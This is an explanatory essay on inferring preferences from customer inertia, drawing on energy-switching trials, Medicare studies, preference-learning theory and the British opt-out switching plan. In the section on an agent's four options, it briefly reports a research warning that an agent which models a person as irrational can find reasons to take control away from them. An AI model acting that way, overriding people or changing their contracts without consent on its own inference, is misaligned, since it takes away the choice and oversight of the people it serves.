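# When staying put is a choice: what agents should infer from user inaction

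## Inaction, preference and friction: the problem of inference

Consumer inertia is the tendency of people to keep the supplier, plan or setting they already have, even when another one looks better. Economists have measured it in electricity, health insurance, pensions and other markets where a contract runs on until somebody ends it. Anyone who acts for a customer, such as a regulator, a financial adviser or an automated service that manages contracts, must decide what to infer when the customer does nothing. Some people stay because they like what they have and others because of effort, ignorance or neglect, but a supplier's records look the same for all of them.

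A British household that has never picked an energy deal, or whose fixed deal has run out, pays its supplier's open-ended standard variable tariff. *Appendix 8.1*, a survey of 6,999 energy customers by Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), estimated that those who could gain from a nearly free choice of supplier, tariff and payment method would save £183 a year on average, or 16% of their bills. A household that could save might still stay because it values how quickly the supplier once fixed a billing error, or because it looked at rival offers and decided that the saving did not justify filling in the forms. It may believe it is already on a fixed deal, or suspect that the advertised saving is bait. It is also possible that nobody in the house has thought about electricity since moving in.

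The household's present tariff is its *status quo*, whether or not anyone chose it. A *default* is what happens to a person who makes no *active choice*, meaning an express decision, including one to stay. The two usually coincide, but they differ if, say, a regulator rules that customers who make no active choice will move to a cheaper tariff next month. *Inertia* is staying, whatever the cause. *Friction* is anything that keeps a person in the status quo other than a liking for it. It includes the *switching cost*, which is the time, money or trouble of changing, and *inattention*, which is never considering the choice. Ignorance and distrust are also friction, because they distort a person's view of the options even when the person considers them. Suppliers can profit from friction through a *loyalty penalty*, the extra that long-standing customers pay compared with new ones.

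### What people say about staying

The most common reason people give for staying with their supplier, that their tariff is satisfactory, is also the hardest to interpret. It seems to reflect an informed judgement for some people and a lack of information for others. The CMA found that 41% of the 1,694 respondents who knew they could switch supplier but had never considered it gave this reason, while 17% mentioned good service and 15% the effort of switching. Half of those without internet access called their tariff satisfactory, compared with 37% of those with it. Yet among people with something to gain, those who had never switched or never considered it could have saved an average of 17% of their bill, against 11% for those who had switched in the past year. Of the people who had shopped around and then stayed, 39% also said their tariff was satisfactory, but they had something to compare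 it with.

The same survey has ample evidence of friction. Two-thirds of those who had neither shopped around nor switched in three years agreed that switching was a hassle they had no time for, and 57% worried that something would go wrong. Of those who had switched in that period, 83% said it was easy, but people who expect an easy switch are the most likely to try one, so this does not show that the worriers were wrong. While 62% trusted their own supplier, only 27% trusted others. When the CMA checked answers against suppliers' records, only 44% of customers on variable rates had correctly said that they were not on a fixed rate.

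This kind of ignorance has persisted. *Understanding Consumers' Energy Tariff Choices* (2025), a study of 3,235 bill payers by Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, found that about 40% believed they were on a fixed tariff, while official data put the share at 11%. Only 24% thought fairly substantial savings were likely to be available.

Ofgem also ran a choice experiment, which comes closer to isolating a preference for the status quo. Respondents saw hypothetical deals and could pick one or stick with what they had, so they couldn't overlook the choice and had no forms to fill in. For a deal that saved £300 a year, with five-star service and no exit fee, the fitted model estimated a 90% chance of switching. Good service from the current supplier made people less willing to leave. Among customers who gave their own supplier five stars, 39% would have moved to a one-star rival for £300,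 compared with 57% of those who gave theirs one or one and a half stars. When the rival also had five stars, the gap narrowed to 87% against 92%. Other results look more like friction. Adding a £50 exit fee to the new deal cut the chance of switching from 90% to 81%, although only customers who later left early would pay it. The people most put off by such fees tended to resemble those who understood them least.

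Hypothetical choices take no effort, though, and people do not always act on them. Gravert, in *From Intent to Inertia* (2024), surveyed 3% of Denmark's working-age population about electricity contracts and linked the answers to smart-meter data showing who then switched. The gap between intending to switch and switching was very large, and the experimental interventions widened it. Surveys therefore show that each of the household's possible reasons for inaction is common, but they are much weaker evidence of which reason applies to a given household.

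### A model of attention and switching cost

A simple model shows where the difficulty lies. Let *v* be the yearly advantage of the best alternative over the status quo, in pounds, as the person sees it and counting service and familiarity as well as price. Let *c* be the switching cost in the same units. A person who attends to the choice switches only if *v* is greater than *c*. A person who does not attend stays, however large *v* may be. Across a population, then:

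share who switch = (share who attend) × (share of attenders for whom *v* > *c*)

Suppose an observer sees 10% of customers switch in a year. Every customer may have looked at the alternatives, and 10% found the gain worth the trouble. It is also possible that only 10% looked and all of them switched, or that 20% looked and half of them switched. The switching rate fits all three accounts equally well, and in the second, every customer may well prefer an alternative.

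Comparing *v* with *c* leaves a further ambiguity, because only the difference between them affects behaviour. A household that values its present supplier at £100 a year and faces no hassle behaves exactly like one that cares nothing for its supplier and faces £100 of hassle. An adviser would want to treat the two differently, because removing the hassle would help only the second. Ignorance and distrust affect *v*. A family that does not believe in the £183 may consider the offer carefully, face no switching cost and still stay, because the advantage it perceives is close to zero.

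Researchers who want to separate these terms need more information than the record of who stayed. *Inattention and Switching Costs as Sources of Inertia in Medicare Part D* (Heiss, McFadden and colleagues, 2016) uses such information to study American prescription-drug insurance. People over 65 choose among roughly 50 private plans, and the system re-enrols them in last year's plan if they do nothing. Only about 10% switch each year, and when someone does not switch, the paper notes, "we do not observe the reason why."

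Their solution has two parts. About 3.4% of people in the data had to make an active choice, nearly all because they were new to the programme, so they could not be inattentive. If their tastes match everyone else's, their choices show what people want when they look, and the remaining difference between their choices and other people's is inertia. The model also relies on different facts driving whether a person looks and which plan they then choose. A rise in the old plan's premium, which the insurer must announce by letter, prompts a person to look. How that premium compares with rival plans' premiums matters only once the person is looking.

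The second stage scores each plan on its premium, expected costs and other features, and adds a bonus for being last year's plan. Dividing this bonus by the weight on the premium gives the switching cost in dollars. A model with no attention stage estimated a switching cost of more than $1,000 a year, in a market where the average premium was about $550. Adding inattention lowered the estimate to roughly $690, and also allowing for differences in how carefully people choose lowered it to about $340. On average, only 23% of people were attentive each year. In simulations, making everyone attentive raised switching from 11% to 69%, while removing switching costs without changing attention raised it only to 19.5%. Making everyone attentive also cut average overspending from $357 to $284, but about a third of people spent more.

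These figures depend on the assumption that new and existing enrollees want the same things, which is plausible but can't be proved from the data. The bonus for last year's plan also still combines any real attachment to the old plan with the trouble of leaving it. *Estimating the Heterogeneous Welfare Effects of Choice Architecture* (Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers, 2016) addressed this problem in the same insurance market by calculating the effects of proposed reforms twice, once assuming that misinformation caused all inertia, and once assuming that informed people stayed because of hassle or because of plan features the researchers could not see. The true effects should lie somewhere between the two estimates.

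The balance also differs between markets. Dressler and Weiergraeber, in *Switching Costs and Limited Awareness in Retail Electricity Markets*, found that both kinds of friction mattered in Belgium, and that removing switching costs in particular would bring large gains. In Texas, by contrast, switching electricity retailer took about 15 minutes and saved around $100 in the first year, yet most households stayed with the old utility for years. Hortaçsu, Madanizadeh and Puller (2017), in *Power to Choose?*, estimated that the old utility's customers looked at alternatives in only about 2% of months, most often just after a large bill. When they did look, they behaved as if the old utility's name were worth $60 a month.

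That $60 may overstate households' preference, because they may have wrongly believed that their choice of retailer affected power cuts. The same regulated company ran the wires and meters whichever retailer they picked. By the fifth year the premium had fallen below $15, which suggests to Hortaçsu and colleagues that people were learning. If so, much of the apparent preference came from a mistaken belief about reliability, though some of it may have been real. The Centre for Competition Policy (2016), a British research centre, points out that some people will prefer a familiar provider despite forgoing considerable savings, and that forcing them to switch would ignore the burden this puts on them.

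### How much a stay should change an estimate

An observer who doesn't know why a person stayed put can still ask how much staying should change the odds that the person prefers the status quo. Suppose that 30% of an adviser's clients prefer the status quo and 70% would prefer the alternative. Of those who prefer the status quo, 99% stay and the rest move by mistake. Of those who would prefer the alternative, 95% also stay, because of friction. Out of 1,000 clients, 297 stay and prefer the status quo, while 665 stay but would rather have moved. The chance that a client who stayed prefers the status quo is therefore 297 out of 962, or about 31%, compared with 30% before the adviser observed anything.

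Now suppose the adviser sends every client an offer that takes one minute to accept, and only 60% of those who would prefer the alternative stay, down from 95%. There are still 297 contented stayers but only 420 reluctant ones, so the estimate rises to about 41%. The table extends the example.

| Of those who would prefer the alternative, share who stay | Chance that someone who stayed prefers the status quo |
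|---|---|
| 95% | 31% |
| 80% | 35% |
| 60% | 41% |
| 30% | 59% |
| 5% | 89% |

The value of staying as evidence depends on the ratio between the two staying rates. At 99% to 95%, staying is almost worthless as evidence, and it becomes stronger evidence only as friction falls. An easy offer is not enough if few people notice it. If clients could move by pressing a button that took no effort, but only 23% noticed it (the attention rate from the Medicare study), 77% of those who wanted to move would stay even if all the others pressed it. The estimate would then reach only 36%.

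Long tenure is weak evidence that a client prefers what they have. If a client stays through ten renewals at the original rates, and each year's decision is independent, the estimate rises from 30% to 39%. Real years are not independent, since a household that leaves this year's letter unopened will probably leave next year's unopened too, so the true figure is lower. A switch is much stronger evidence about preference. In the original example, only 38 clients in 1,000 switch, and just 3 of them preferred what they had, so a single switch lowers the estimate from 30% to 8%.

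An adviser can't learn the 30% or the 95% used in this calculation just by watching clients stay. An adviser who wrongly believes the offer was easy to act on will infer too much from a client's silence.

### Why no amount of watching is enough

Watching the household for longer, and at more prices, would not reveal its preferences unless the observer also brought in assumptions from outside the data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They worked in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's reasoning, habits and biases. The observer sees only the resulting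 behaviour, called the policy π, and looks for a pair (*p*, *R*) such that *p*(*R*) = π.

By the theorem, for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof is simply to choose the planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. At least three accounts therefore perfectly fit the behaviour of the household on the expensive tariff: the family has no preferences and acts from habit, it wants exactly what it does and chooses perfectly, or it detests its tariff and reliably picks whatever it likes least. The theorem holds even if the observer knows how the family would act in every situation, so more observation cannot help.

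Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the two accounts that seem silly. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward together. Any account has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the silly ones contain hardly anything more. Flipping the sign of both the reward and the planner also gives an account of about the same length with exactly opposite preferences. They conjecture that a realistic account is longer, because it has to specify which biases a person has and how strong they are, and they support this with qualitative arguments. They prove the other claims, given a reasonable programming language.

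People nonetheless judge one another's mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what roughly sensible behaviour looks like. Observation alone cannot supply these beliefs. They call their result "no reason for despair", and hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, will suffice. The Medicare estimates, for example, assume that people who compare plans choose sensibly, with some noise, and that newcomers resemble everyone else. The $340 estimate depends on those assumptions.

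*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) shows what such assumptions make it possible to infer. Its program compares many possible people, who differ in what they want, what they believe, how noisily they choose and how steeply they discount the future, and calculates which of them would probably have produced the observed actions. In one test, a simulated diner eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A standard model infers that the diner prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The paper's program allows for temptation, since the diner passes the doughnut shop on the way, and gives a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the café. In another test, a diner may be heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it is closed. Human judges offered similar explanations of such behaviour.

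The kind of temptation they model can also delay switching. A person who discounts hyperbolically takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. Such a person can sincerely plan to change tariff next month, while the form-filling is still distant, then put it off when the month comes. This household is attentive and wants to switch, but stays put, which may be part of what the Danish study picked up. The 0.59 is barely better than a coin toss, and it depends on which weaknesses the program allows for. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a few actions often don't identify a single set of preferences.

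Evidence about how a person decided can narrow the range further. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player who calls a bet either to win money or to flatter an opponent by losing. The call looks the same either way, but the player's reasoning would reveal the motive, because with one motive the player estimates the odds from the cards and with the other from the opponent's manner. For a household, similar evidence might be whether anyone opened a comparison site before the renewal date. Ketcham and colleagues combined a survey question, which tested whether people understood that their drug costs would vary between plans, with a check on whether the chosen plan made sense under any reasonable preferences. By that standard, 58% of choices were informed. If the other choices reflected real preferences, the people who made them enjoyed risk and strongly disliked switching,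 but they were more probably confused.

### Four things an agent can do

An agent that has formed a view of what the household wants, however uncertain, has four options. It can leave the tariff alone, ask the household to make an active choice, announce a change and make it unless the household objects, or change the tariff without asking.

The three options carry different risks of error. Leaving things alone harms nobody who likes the status quo, but it keeps costing everyone else money and gives the agent almost no new information. Asking can provide a great deal of information if the user reads the question. Changing things without asking relies entirely on the agent's inference. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that an agent which models a person as irrational and tries to serve that person's supposed preferences can find reasons to take control away from them.

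Giving households notice and a veto may be a safe middle course. But a household that does not object has again done nothing, so the same calculation applies to its silence. If the letter went unread, or objecting meant an hour on the telephone, the absence of a veto is no better evidence that the household wants the new tariff than years of staying were that it wanted the old one.

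## Letters to energy customers: what happened when switching was made easy

When the CMA finished its investigation of the British energy market in June 2016, 70% of household customers of the six largest suppliers were on a default tariff. Out-Law News (2016) reported that these customers could save more than £300 by switching. The CMA concluded that weak customer response was harming competition, and put the cost to consumers at £1.4 billion a year. The economist Littlechild, in *The challenge of removing a mistaken price cap*, denies that there was any such loss and argues that customers had valid reasons for not changing supplier, a disagreement that counting the customers who stayed could not settle.

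The CMA recommended that Ofgem run a continuing programme of research, using randomised trials where appropriate, to find better ways of prompting customers to choose. Ofgem introduced licence powers to make suppliers take part. It aimed to help people who might want to save money but faced some barrier, not to get everyone to switch. In an early trial, a single letter listing three cheaper tariffs had only a modest effect. Ofgem then designed a scheme that removed as much of the work of switching as possible.

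### The five trials

Ofgem (2019) ran five "collective switch" trials with three suppliers between February 2018 and April 2019. In a collective switch, an organiser gathers customers and invites suppliers to bid for them with a tariff that is not on open sale. Ofgem appointed a price comparison service, energyhelpline, to hold the auctions and handle the switches. Each customer in the trials had been on their supplier's standard variable tariff for at least three years. Ofgem left out several groups, including homes with prepayment or smart meters and people who had opted out of marketing, partly because some of them could not have taken the deal.

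Customers received three letters over seven weeks. They learned from the first letter that they were on one of the most expensive types of tariff, that they would soon be offered an exclusive deal, and that their supplier would pass their details to energyhelpline unless they objected. The second showed how much the household would save over a year, calculated from its tariff and past consumption, along with the new supplier's name and the deal's closing date. The third was a reminder sent shortly before that date. Because energyhelpline already held the household's data, customers who wanted to switch had to give only their name and postcode. They could switch online, but in every trial about two-thirds or more of those who switched through energyhelpline did so by phone, where an adviser could also talk them through other tariffs.

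In the earlier model's terms, the letters drew attention to the choice and lowered the switching cost *c*. They also raised the perceived advantage *v*, through the savings figure, Ofgem's endorsement and the negotiated deal.

The supplier in the first trial was Scottish Power, according to MoneySavingExpert (2018), a consumer website. Ofgem assigned 25,000 of the supplier's customers to supplier-branded letters, 25,000 to Ofgem-branded letters, and 5,000 to a control group that received only the usual statutory mail. Partway through, Ofgem moved 4,815 people out of the Ofgem-branded group and had their reminder sent in the supplier's envelope. The second and third trials each had 90,000 people in the main group and 5,000 in the control group. Another 10,000 received "open market" letters, which showed a saving based on energyhelpline's cheapest tariff but named no deal.

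Two smaller trials used the same supplier as the first. In one, with 2,750 people, the deal came from a less familiar company. The other involved 5,140 people who had stayed put during the first trial, half of whom received a new set of letters six months later. The table gives the share of each group that asked to switch.

| Trial and type of letter | With letters | Control group | Gap in percentage points |
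|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, supplier's branding | 26.9% | 2.6% | 24.3 |
| First trial, Ofgem's branding | 15.0% | 2.6% | 12.4 |
| First trial, Ofgem's branding, reminder in supplier's envelope | 18.5% | 2.6% | 15.9 |
| Second trial, exclusive deal | 24% | 3.5% | 20.5 |
| Second trial, open market | 17.5% | 3.5% | 14 |
| Third trial, exclusive deal | 29.5% | 4.5% | 25 |
| Third trial, open market | 24.5% | 4.5% | 20 |
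| Less familiar supplier | 19% | 4% | 15 |
| Second set of letters after six months | 14% | 2% | 12 |

People who switched in the first trial stood to save an average of £299 a year, according to Ofgem's *Active Choice Collective Switch Trial* (2018). The switching rates count all requests to switch, including those that didn't go through and those for another tariff with the same supplier.

Two of the main trials had complications. During the first, the supplier was also sending notices of a price rise. The control group faced the same rise, so the rise alone cannot explain the gap between the groups, but it may have made the letters more persuasive. In the second, the supplier provided wrong consumption data for 19,276 households, and Ofgem excluded these and other cases, about 29% of the sample in total. The government's new cap on default tariffs also reduced the available savings before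 that trial ended. The third trial ran as planned, under the cap, and produced the largest gap.

### What the gap shows

The letters went to randomly chosen customers, so without the letters the groups should have switched at about the same rate. In the first trial, then, about 24 in every 100 customers had been staying put because of something the supplier-branded letters changed.

Friction may not have been what held back all 24. Some may have known about the ordinary deals on the market, judged them not worth the trouble, and switched only because the auction produced a better one. The open market letters help to test this, since they offered no exclusive deal. They still raised switching by 14 points in the second trial and 20 in the third, most of the effect of the full scheme. Some people might also have switched later anyway.

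The first trial also supports the earlier point that long tenure is weak evidence of preference. Among people who had been on the standard tariff for three to six years, 23.1% switched, compared with 22.0% for six to twelve years and 18.2% for more than twelve. If the longest-standing customers had mostly stayed because they were content, far fewer of them should have switched when the process became easier.

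Many people who ignored the first letters had not made a settled decision to stay. When new letters went out six months later, 14% of the people who received them switched, compared with 2% of similar people who did not get them. Out of 100 customers, about 27 would switch after the first letters, and another 10 of the remaining 73 would switch after the second. An adviser who assumed all 73 had considered the offer and declined it would be wrong about several of them.

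The calculation is rough, because the second round excluded people who had moved house or changed tariff since the first, and the savings on offer had changed. Some of the ten may have reconsidered for good reasons. One customer told interviewers that they had been "quite happy" until prices went up. But only a handful of those interviewed after the second round remembered the letters from six months earlier, so it's unlikely that many were reversing a decision they had thought hard about.

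### The people who still stayed

Roughly 70% of customers in the most successful groups did not switch, and the trial results are compatible with very different explanations. Suppose that 30 customers in 100 prefer their present tariff, as in the earlier worked example, and that only people who want to move do so. If 27 switch, the 73 who stay include 30 who are content and 43 who would rather have moved, so the chance that someone who stayed is content is 41%. If 60 in 100 prefer their present tariff and 27 still switch, the chance is 82%.

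Interviews give some idea of the mixture. Gleed, Waterhouse and Wiles (2019), in *Second collective switch, reengagement and small supplier trials research*, spoke to 92 people from the later trials, including 20 who had done nothing. Most of the 20 had understood and liked the letters, and blamed their inaction on procrastination, lack of time or laziness. Some still hoped to switch. One asked, "why don't you switch me?", and another wanted the supplier to change the tariff and send a letter afterwards. The UK government later proposed testing something similar, moving customers unless they objected.

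Ten other interviewees had contacted energyhelpline and then stayed. They generally found the service easy to use, but doubted the suppliers on offer. Several had looked up customer ratings and disliked what they found, and some discovered that the saving was smaller than the one in the letter. These people had considered the alternative and rejected it, so their inaction is much better evidence of preference than the inaction of someone who left the letters in a pile. But people who consider an offer can still be mistaken, and a few turned down the less familiar supplier because they wrongly thought it offered only online accounts.

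The interviews cannot show how common each reason was. The researchers filled quotas for each type of customer instead of drawing a representative sample, and they selected people partly by whether they recalled the letters, so people who threw the envelopes away unopened are probably under-represented. *Collective Switch Trial* (Gleed and Higgins, 2018) reports interviews with 46 people from the first trial. Only five of them had not switched, and three of those five said they still planned to. The Danish evidence on the gap between intending to switch and switching suggests that some of the three never did.

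A larger study shows how many people turn down savings even after asking to see them. In 2012 the consumer organisation Which? and the campaign group 38 Degrees ran a collective switch called The Big Switch. People who signed up gave details of their energy use and received a personal offer from the winning bidder, Co-operative Energy. To accept, they had to provide little more than their name, address, date of birth and bank details. *Switching Energy Suppliers*, by Deller, Giulietti and colleagues, examines about 87,000 participants whose decision should have been fairly simple, because they had a single supplier and had chosen the online direct debit auction. The typical saving was £112.50 a year, about 10% of the bill. Only 27% switched, and even when the saving was more than £300, fewer than half did.

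This is almost the same rate as in Ofgem's first trial, but the people were different. Ofgem wrote to customers who had ignored the market for years, while everyone in The Big Switch had taken the trouble to join. Most of them still stayed, and the reason can't be that they had never thought about switching. The savings were also smaller than in Ofgem's trial, which may explain some of the refusals.

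About nine months later, Deller and colleagues surveyed participants about their reasons, focusing on 7,367 who had joined to save money. Some of the results look like preference. Of those who stayed, 82% were happy with their original supplier's service, compared with 74% of those who left. People who preferred Co-operative Energy's ethical or environmental record were 11.5 percentage points more likely to switch than those who had no preference. Other results look more like friction. People who strongly agreed that the offer came at an especially busy time were 23 points less likely to switch. Participants who were also shown a second, cheaper offer from another company were 6 points less likely to switch than those shown only one. An exit fee reduced switching as much as losing about £120 in savings, although the average fee was around £50.

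Deller and colleagues conclude that most of these factors fit a largely rational decision, and that moving people automatically to a cheaper supplier would leave some of them worse off. The survey supports the second conclusion better than the first. People described their preferences months after they had acted, and someone who had let the offer lapse might well remember having been busy or having liked the old supplier. Being too busy to accept is also a weak reason for an agent to leave the tariff alone, because a person who ignores a letter in a bad week may be acting rationally without having expressed any liking for the more expensive tariff.

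### The effect of the supplier's name

In Ofgem's first trial, changing the letters' branding from the regulator's to the supplier's raised switching from 15.0% to 26.9%. The exclusive deal, savings calculation and telephone service were the same in both groups. Had Ofgem tested only its own letters, it would have concluded that they had caused about 12 customers in 100 to switch, and that 85 had stayed despite an easy offer. But about 12 of those 85 would have switched if the same offer had come under the supplier's name. Comparing customers who get letters with those who don't therefore measures how many people a particular letter moves, not how many people friction is holding in place.

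Part of the explanation is probably that people are more likely to open mail from a company that bills them. Among people whose Ofgem reminder came in their supplier's envelope, 18.5% switched, 3.5 points more than among those whose reminder came in Ofgem's envelope. The letter inside was the same, so the difference presumably came from how many people opened it or took it seriously enough to read it. Only one of the three envelopes changed, and the effect might have been larger if all of them had.

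The supplier's name also seems to have changed how some people felt about staying. Gleed and Higgins found that a minority resented their supplier for keeping them on an expensive tariff, or for telling them only because the regulator had forced it to. One customer had been "quite happy to stick with them until I got that letter." Another felt thrown out with the rubbish. If such reactions were common, some of the additional switching came from a new dislike of the supplier rather than from switching being easier. The branding effect therefore makes both groups harder to interpret, because some people who stayed would have moved if they had opened the letter, and some who moved had been content until they read it.

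Supplier-branded letters led far more people to switch than Ofgem-branded ones, but interviews alone would have suggested the opposite. Of the 19 interviewees who had received Ofgem-branded letters, 18 called them very influential, compared with 16 of the 27 who had received the supplier's version. Nearly all the interviewees had switched, so they could describe what persuaded them once they had read a letter, but not why others had left theirs unread.

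The same problem affects the choice about sharing data. Of about 254,000 people assigned to receive letters across the five trials, 911 opted out of having their details passed on and 81 complained. Ofgem infers that customers are happy to let their supplier share data this way. The small number of complaints suggests that few people were angry, but a person who never read the first letter had no real chance to object. One interviewee had put the letters aside without knowing they could opt out, and later went online to try to switch. That customer evidently liked the scheme, but had not knowingly agreed to the data transfer.

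### Why switching is also a noisy signal

In the earlier worked example, only about 8% of those who switched had preferred what they already had. Real customers make more mistakes than that. Wilson and Waddams Price (2010), in *Do consumers switch to the best supplier?*, studied two sets of British electricity customers. Those who had switched purely for price together captured less than half of the savings available to them, and at least 17% ended up worse off.

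An earlier draft, *Irrationality in Consumers' Switching Decisions* (2005), describes a June 2000 survey of households, about a year after the market had fully opened. Of 394 that had switched, a third had moved to a more expensive supplier and paid an average of £16.53 a year more. Better service does not seem to be the reason, since 77% said they had switched to pay less and only 6% mentioned differences in quality or service. A tenth mentioned the influence of a sales agent, and 4% said they had been conned or had not known they were switching. Customers also chose less well in regions with more suppliers, which suggested to Wilson and Waddams Price that the number of options was confusing them.

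The survey deliberately over-represented poorer households, and it is more than 25 years old. People shown a calculated saving, as Ofgem's customers were, should be less likely to switch to a more expensive tariff. But their choices were still weak evidence of which of the cheaper tariffs they liked best. In the first trial, about half of those who switched took the deal named in the letter, although it was not the cheapest on the market. About 70% did in the second and third trials. Those who took the named deal in the first trial saved an average of £261, while those who took a different deal through energyhelpline saved £352. The two groups may have had different bills, so the £91 difference is only a rough guide to what the simpler choice cost.

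An agent could reasonably infer from such a switch that the customer wanted to pay less and was willing to leave the old tariff, but it would have much less reason to think the customer wanted to keep the new one. The exclusive deals fixed prices for one year, after which a household that did nothing would return to a default tariff.

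## The British plan to switch energy customers unless they objected

Customers who received Ofgem's letters had to opt in to switch, so those who did nothing stayed on their existing tariff (Littlechild, 2019, *Ofgem's collective switching trial*). In July 2021 the British government proposed testing *opt-out* switching, which would move households to a cheaper tariff with another supplier unless they objected. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), which then ran energy policy, hoped to learn how many people on expensive default tariffs wanted to be on them.

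BEIS's *Tackling the loyalty penalty in the retail energy market* (2021) makes the case for trying opt-out switching. In 2020, 60% of customers were on default tariffs, and they could have saved an average of £290 a year by moving to a fixed deal, even with a price cap already in place. BEIS expected that most long-standing default customers would stay where they were even under a good opt-in scheme. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began as a government unit, welcomed opt-out switching as going "with the grain of human behaviour." BEIS admitted that some people would end up on a tariff they would not have chosen, but pointed out that this also happens when suppliers roll customers onto a default.

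### How the switch would have worked

BEIS's *Domestic energy retail consultation* (2021) proposed testing the plan on a few thousand households from a limited number of suppliers, in several rounds over up to two years. Anyone on a default tariff could be eligible, including people who had deliberately picked a standard variable tariff. The first rounds would probably exclude customers on the Priority Services Register (for people who need extra help because of age, illness or disability) and those eligible for the Warm Home Discount (a rebate for poorer households). BEIS would add customers with more complex needs only if the early rounds went well. It also considered aiming the test at people who had already ignored an opt-in offer.

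A "delivery body" would find the new tariff, either by auction or by applying set criteria to deals already on sale. BEIS doubted that an auction for a few thousand customers would attract good bids. Under either method, it proposed to compare tariffs on price alone, as long as the supplier met minimum standards in areas such as customer service.

A household would first be told that its supplier was about to share its data, and could refuse. A letter would then give the new tariff, the predicted saving and the date of the switch, and reminders would follow. The household would only have to say that it objected, and BEIS wanted people to be able to do this by phone or post. A household that noticed too late could ask for a *switch-back*, a return to its old supplier. The new tariff would have no exit fee, and Ofgem was planning rules that would let customers go back on equivalent terms if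 they cancelled within 14 days of the switch. After those 14 days, the old supplier might run a credit check and offer only a prepayment meter.

Payment was a harder problem because about 70% of default-tariff customers paid by Direct Debit, which a new supplier cannot set up without the customer's consent. BEIS considered sending these customers bills to pay in arrears, which usually costs more, or delaying the switch until they had set up a new Direct Debit. It acknowledged that the second approach would effectively make the scheme opt-in again. Under that approach, a customer who never opened the letter would have moved to a new supplier if they paid by quarterly bill, but stayed with the old one if they paid by Direct Debit.

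### What objections would measure

BEIS expected the number of opt-outs and switch-backs to show roughly what share of customers were content with a more expensive default tariff. It reasoned that objecting would take so little effort that people who preferred their old tariff would do it. This reasoning has some merit, because customers would have to act to stay, whereas in Ofgem's trials they had to act to leave. An objection would therefore be much stronger evidence of a household's preference than an ignored offer was. It is harder to infer what the people who didn't object wanted.

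Officials had tested the idea with some customers two years earlier. Ofgem's *Pioneering policy making* (2019) describes conversations with 117 energy customers in homes, public places and charity workshops, and some of these customers saw a mock-up of an opt-out letter. One woman thought that switching by doing nothing was "pretty cool." Another, who was in debt, rarely opened her post and probably wouldn't have noticed the letter. A man whose health problem affected his memory had stayed with his supplier for years because familiarity mattered to him, and he worried that he would forget the letter had come. The right to object was meant to protect preferences like his, but he might well have failed to use it. A woman with severe anxiety, who sent her letters by tracked delivery and went to the post office in the evening to avoid crowds, could have found even objecting an ordeal.

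Some people would have opted out because they objected to the plan itself rather than to the tariff. One woman said that the organisers had no right to do this and would "stand no chance" in court, so she would presumably have opted out whatever she thought of her supplier. Ofgem found such reactions much less common than it had expected, but its researchers had sought out people in vulnerable circumstances and could not measure how common any reaction was.

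Two imaginary groups of 1,000 customers show how much this matters. In the first, many people prefer their current tariff, but most of them miss the letter or never get round to replying. In the second, few people prefer their current tariff, but nearly all of them object, and so do some others who find the letter alarming.

| Out of 1,000 customers | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer their present tariff | 300 | 100 |
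| Prefer it and object | 120 | 80 |
| Would prefer the new tariff but object anyway | 35 | 75 |
| Total who opt out | 155 | 155 |
| Moved despite preferring to stay | 180 | 20 |

BEIS would have seen an opt-out rate of 15.5% in both groups. That is about half the true share of people who prefer their present tariff in the first group, and one and a half times the true share in the second. The scheme would also have switched nine times as many people against their wishes in the first group as in the second. The first group is plausible, because people rarely opt out even of poor defaults, as the evidence on American drug insurance in the next section shows.

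Counting the customers who switched back would have identified some of the 180, perhaps when their first bill arrived. But the 14 days could easily run out before then, and switching back takes effort, so friction keeps people with the new supplier just as it kept them with the old one. Others might switch back because of a muddled bill, even though they were happy with the new price.

BEIS planned to supplement these counts with surveys, interviews, and rounds in which it would treat groups of customers differently. Those rounds could have tested how well opt-outs measured customers' preferences. If half the households had received a prepaid opt-out card and had opted out at twice the rate of the rest, the lower rate among the rest would have reflected the effort of opting out, or failure to notice the option, more than approval of the switch. BEIS was also considering a later round in which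 customers could avoid the switch only by choosing a different tariff. That might have increased competition, but customers could not have opted out to keep their existing tariff, so the opt-out rate would no longer have measured that preference.

Leaving vulnerable customers out of the first rounds sensibly protected them, but it also limited the evidence. A low opt-out rate among people who open their post and have no debts is little evidence of how the man with the memory problem would fare.

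### What consumer groups made of it

Citizens Advice, the charity that represents energy customers in policy debates, supported the opt-in scheme because strong evidence backed it. It called the opt-out version "a far more challenging proposition, with fundamental questions over consent and consumer choice." It accepted that the overall benefits for participants could be significant, but wanted thorough testing before anyone treated the idea as a mass-market option.

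The older people's charity Age UK was keener. In its response to the plan, *Domestic energy retail consultation* (2021), it saw "significant potential to help those most in need", subject to conditions. People had to be able to object offline, because 42% of those aged 75 and over did not use the internet. Debt repayment plans and other support had to continue after the switch, and the tests had to examine the effects on older people in particular.

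The condition about support also affects how to interpret a household's inaction. One person told Ofgem's researchers that their supplier gave them an emergency top-up in a difficult month and let them repay it later. A price comparison alone would have shown that person as overpaying, even though their supplier provided valuable help that a new one might not.

The comparison site Uswitch (2021), which had a commercial interest in people choosing for themselves, criticized "broad-brush models" and wanted more targeted support for households struggling to pay. It also advised customers in July that switching was still the best way to get value from their energy tariff, but this was no longer true by the autumn.

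### The autumn when doing nothing was cheaper

In summer 2021, Ofgem set the cap that would apply from October. Wholesale gas prices then rose steeply, but the cap was not due to change until April 2022, as Ofgem told customers in *How you're protected when energy firms collapse*. Customers on default tariffs therefore paid a price based on older, lower costs, while new fixed deals reflected current ones. By December, according to the comparison site SimplySwitch, the only fixed tariffs available were hundreds of pounds more expensive than standard variable ones.

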